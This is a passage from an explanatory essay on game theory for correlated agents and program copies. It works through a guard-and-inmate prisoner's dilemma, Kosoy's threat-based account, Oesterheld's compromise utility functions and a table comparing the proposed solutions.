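To see whether a player could do better with another rule, suppose it cooperates with a fixed probability $k$ whatever the other does. The other player's rule makes it cooperate with a probability of almost exactly $k$ too. With the ordinary payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, the first player expects about

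$$2k^2 + 3k(1-k) + (1-k)^2 = 1+k,$$

so it should always cooperate. But if defecting alone pays 5, the total becomes $1+3k-2k^2$, which peaks at 2.125 when $k=\tfrac34$. Always cooperating gives only 2, so the cooperative rules are no longer an equilibrium. The guard's extra 1 makes no difference to this comparison.

In reply to a question about asymmetric payoffs, Kosoy says the cooperative result fails whenever mutual cooperation gives a player less than the average of their payoffs from defecting alone and cooperating alone. For the inmate, that average is 2.5 and mutual cooperation gives 2, so her account fails in the same game in which one of the copies loses out. She doesn't say what would replace mutual cooperation there. She describes the work as promising but immature, and leaves open whether higher levels of threats settle down or always lead to efficient outcomes.

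### Sharing one compromise

Oesterheld's proposal is closest to the policy version, because the players all maximise the same thing. He considers agents who are too far apart to affect each other but whose decisions are correlated. He proposes that each adopt a compromise utility function, a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, expecting the others to do the same.

If every player likes one gamble at least as much as another, the compromise should rank it at least as high. When the players maximise expected utility, only a weighted sum of their utility functions meets this mild condition, by a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. Oesterheld argues against giving one's own goals extra weight, because everyone else would then do the same. Suppose two players in similar situations can each take $x$ for themselves or give slightly more than $x$ to the other. Both gain if both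 give, but players who favour themselves even a little will miss some of these gains.

The guard and the inmate can apply the proposal easily with the milder payoffs. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, whatever the other does. With equal weights, cooperating adds 1 to the total, so each copy cooperates without predicting the other or listing any policies. Oesterheld notes that this simplicity depends on each player's action contributing separately to everyone's utility. When a player who defects alone gets 5, the contributions are no longer separate, and the guard has to know what the inmate will do.

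Choosing the weights is harder. Someone who didn't know which player they would be might favour equal weights, but Oesterheld recognises that these mean nothing until the players' utilities share a common unit. He rejects creating one by rescaling every utility function to run from 0 to 1, because a compromise between a millionaire and a beggar might then take half the millionaire's resources and give her little in return, leaving her no reason to join. He prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain, though he leaves open how to measure that gain and from what baseline.

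The weights can also change with what the players know. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a machine will make either strawberry or vanilla cake, and each of two players can then send one cake to himself or 1.2 cakes to the other. Player 1 values a strawberry cake at 2 and a vanilla cake at 1, and player 2 values them the other way round. Suppose that both flavours are equally likely. Before the players learn the flavour, their situations are symmetrical, so they give each other equal weight. If the machine makes vanilla, player 1 gives his cake away and player 2 keeps his own. Player 1 gets nothing, and player 2 gets 2.2 cakes, worth 4.4 to him.

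If the players chose new weights after learning the flavour, they might double player 1's weight. Each would then send his cake to the other, and they would get 1.2 and 2.4. Without a compromise, each would keep his own cake, and they would get 1 and 2. Averaged over both flavours, each player gets 2.2 by keeping the original weights, 1.8 by choosing new ones, and 1.5 by not compromising. Both players would therefore commit to the original weights beforehand, although one of them is certain to regret it. Player 1 is in the same position as the inmate who has to accept 0.

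Fair weights may not exist once the players know their positions. No weights select mutual cooperation when defecting alone yields 5, so a guard and an inmate who choose weights after the draw can only choose which of them loses, unless they use a lottery. Oesterheld finds the same problem when players divide cake already knowing who owns what. Each flavour goes entirely to the player with the highest weighted value for it, and somebody gets no cake whatever the weights, unless two players' weighted values happen to be equal.

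The compromise can also set a goal without settling who should act to achieve it. In Oesterheld's variant of another Hofstadter game, 20 people can each send in their name. If exactly five do so, those five get a billion dollars each. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. Maximising the total requires exactly five replies, which was already clear from the rules. If everyone has to reply with the same probability, the best choice is one quarter, and they succeed about 20% of the time. Copies numbered from 1 to 20 could do much better by following the policy "reply if your number is 5 or less". As in the number game, they would need a policy that assigns different actions to different numbers.

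The proposals give different results in the two games that cause them the most trouble:

| Standard | Defecting alone pays 5 or 6 (guard, inmate) | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Average over roles | 6, 0 or 1, 5, depending on the tie-breaker | three-way tie at 2 |
| Nash bargaining | 3.5, 2.5 on average | 2, 2 |
| Fourny's elimination | 3, 2 | no solution |
| Kosoy's first-level threats | not certain cooperation; otherwise open | not worked out |
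| Oesterheld's compromise, equal weights | 6, 0 or 1, 5, but doesn't say which | three-way tie at 2 |

(The Nash result for chicken uses a crash as the fallback.)

The outcome depends on which standard the other player uses. If the guard averages over roles and its tie-breaker tells guards to defect, while the inmate follows Fourny, the guard gets 6 and the inmate gets 0. If both average but break the tie in opposite ways, they may both defect. Slepnev and Demski take seriously the possibility that game theory will end up with a "zoo of solutions" instead of one correct answer, though Demski is more hopeful that it won't. Having many solutions isn't a problem for copies of one program, because they will all use whichever standard the program contains. Strangers have to coordinate on one, which is harder than the number game because the guard and the inmate would each prefer a different answer.
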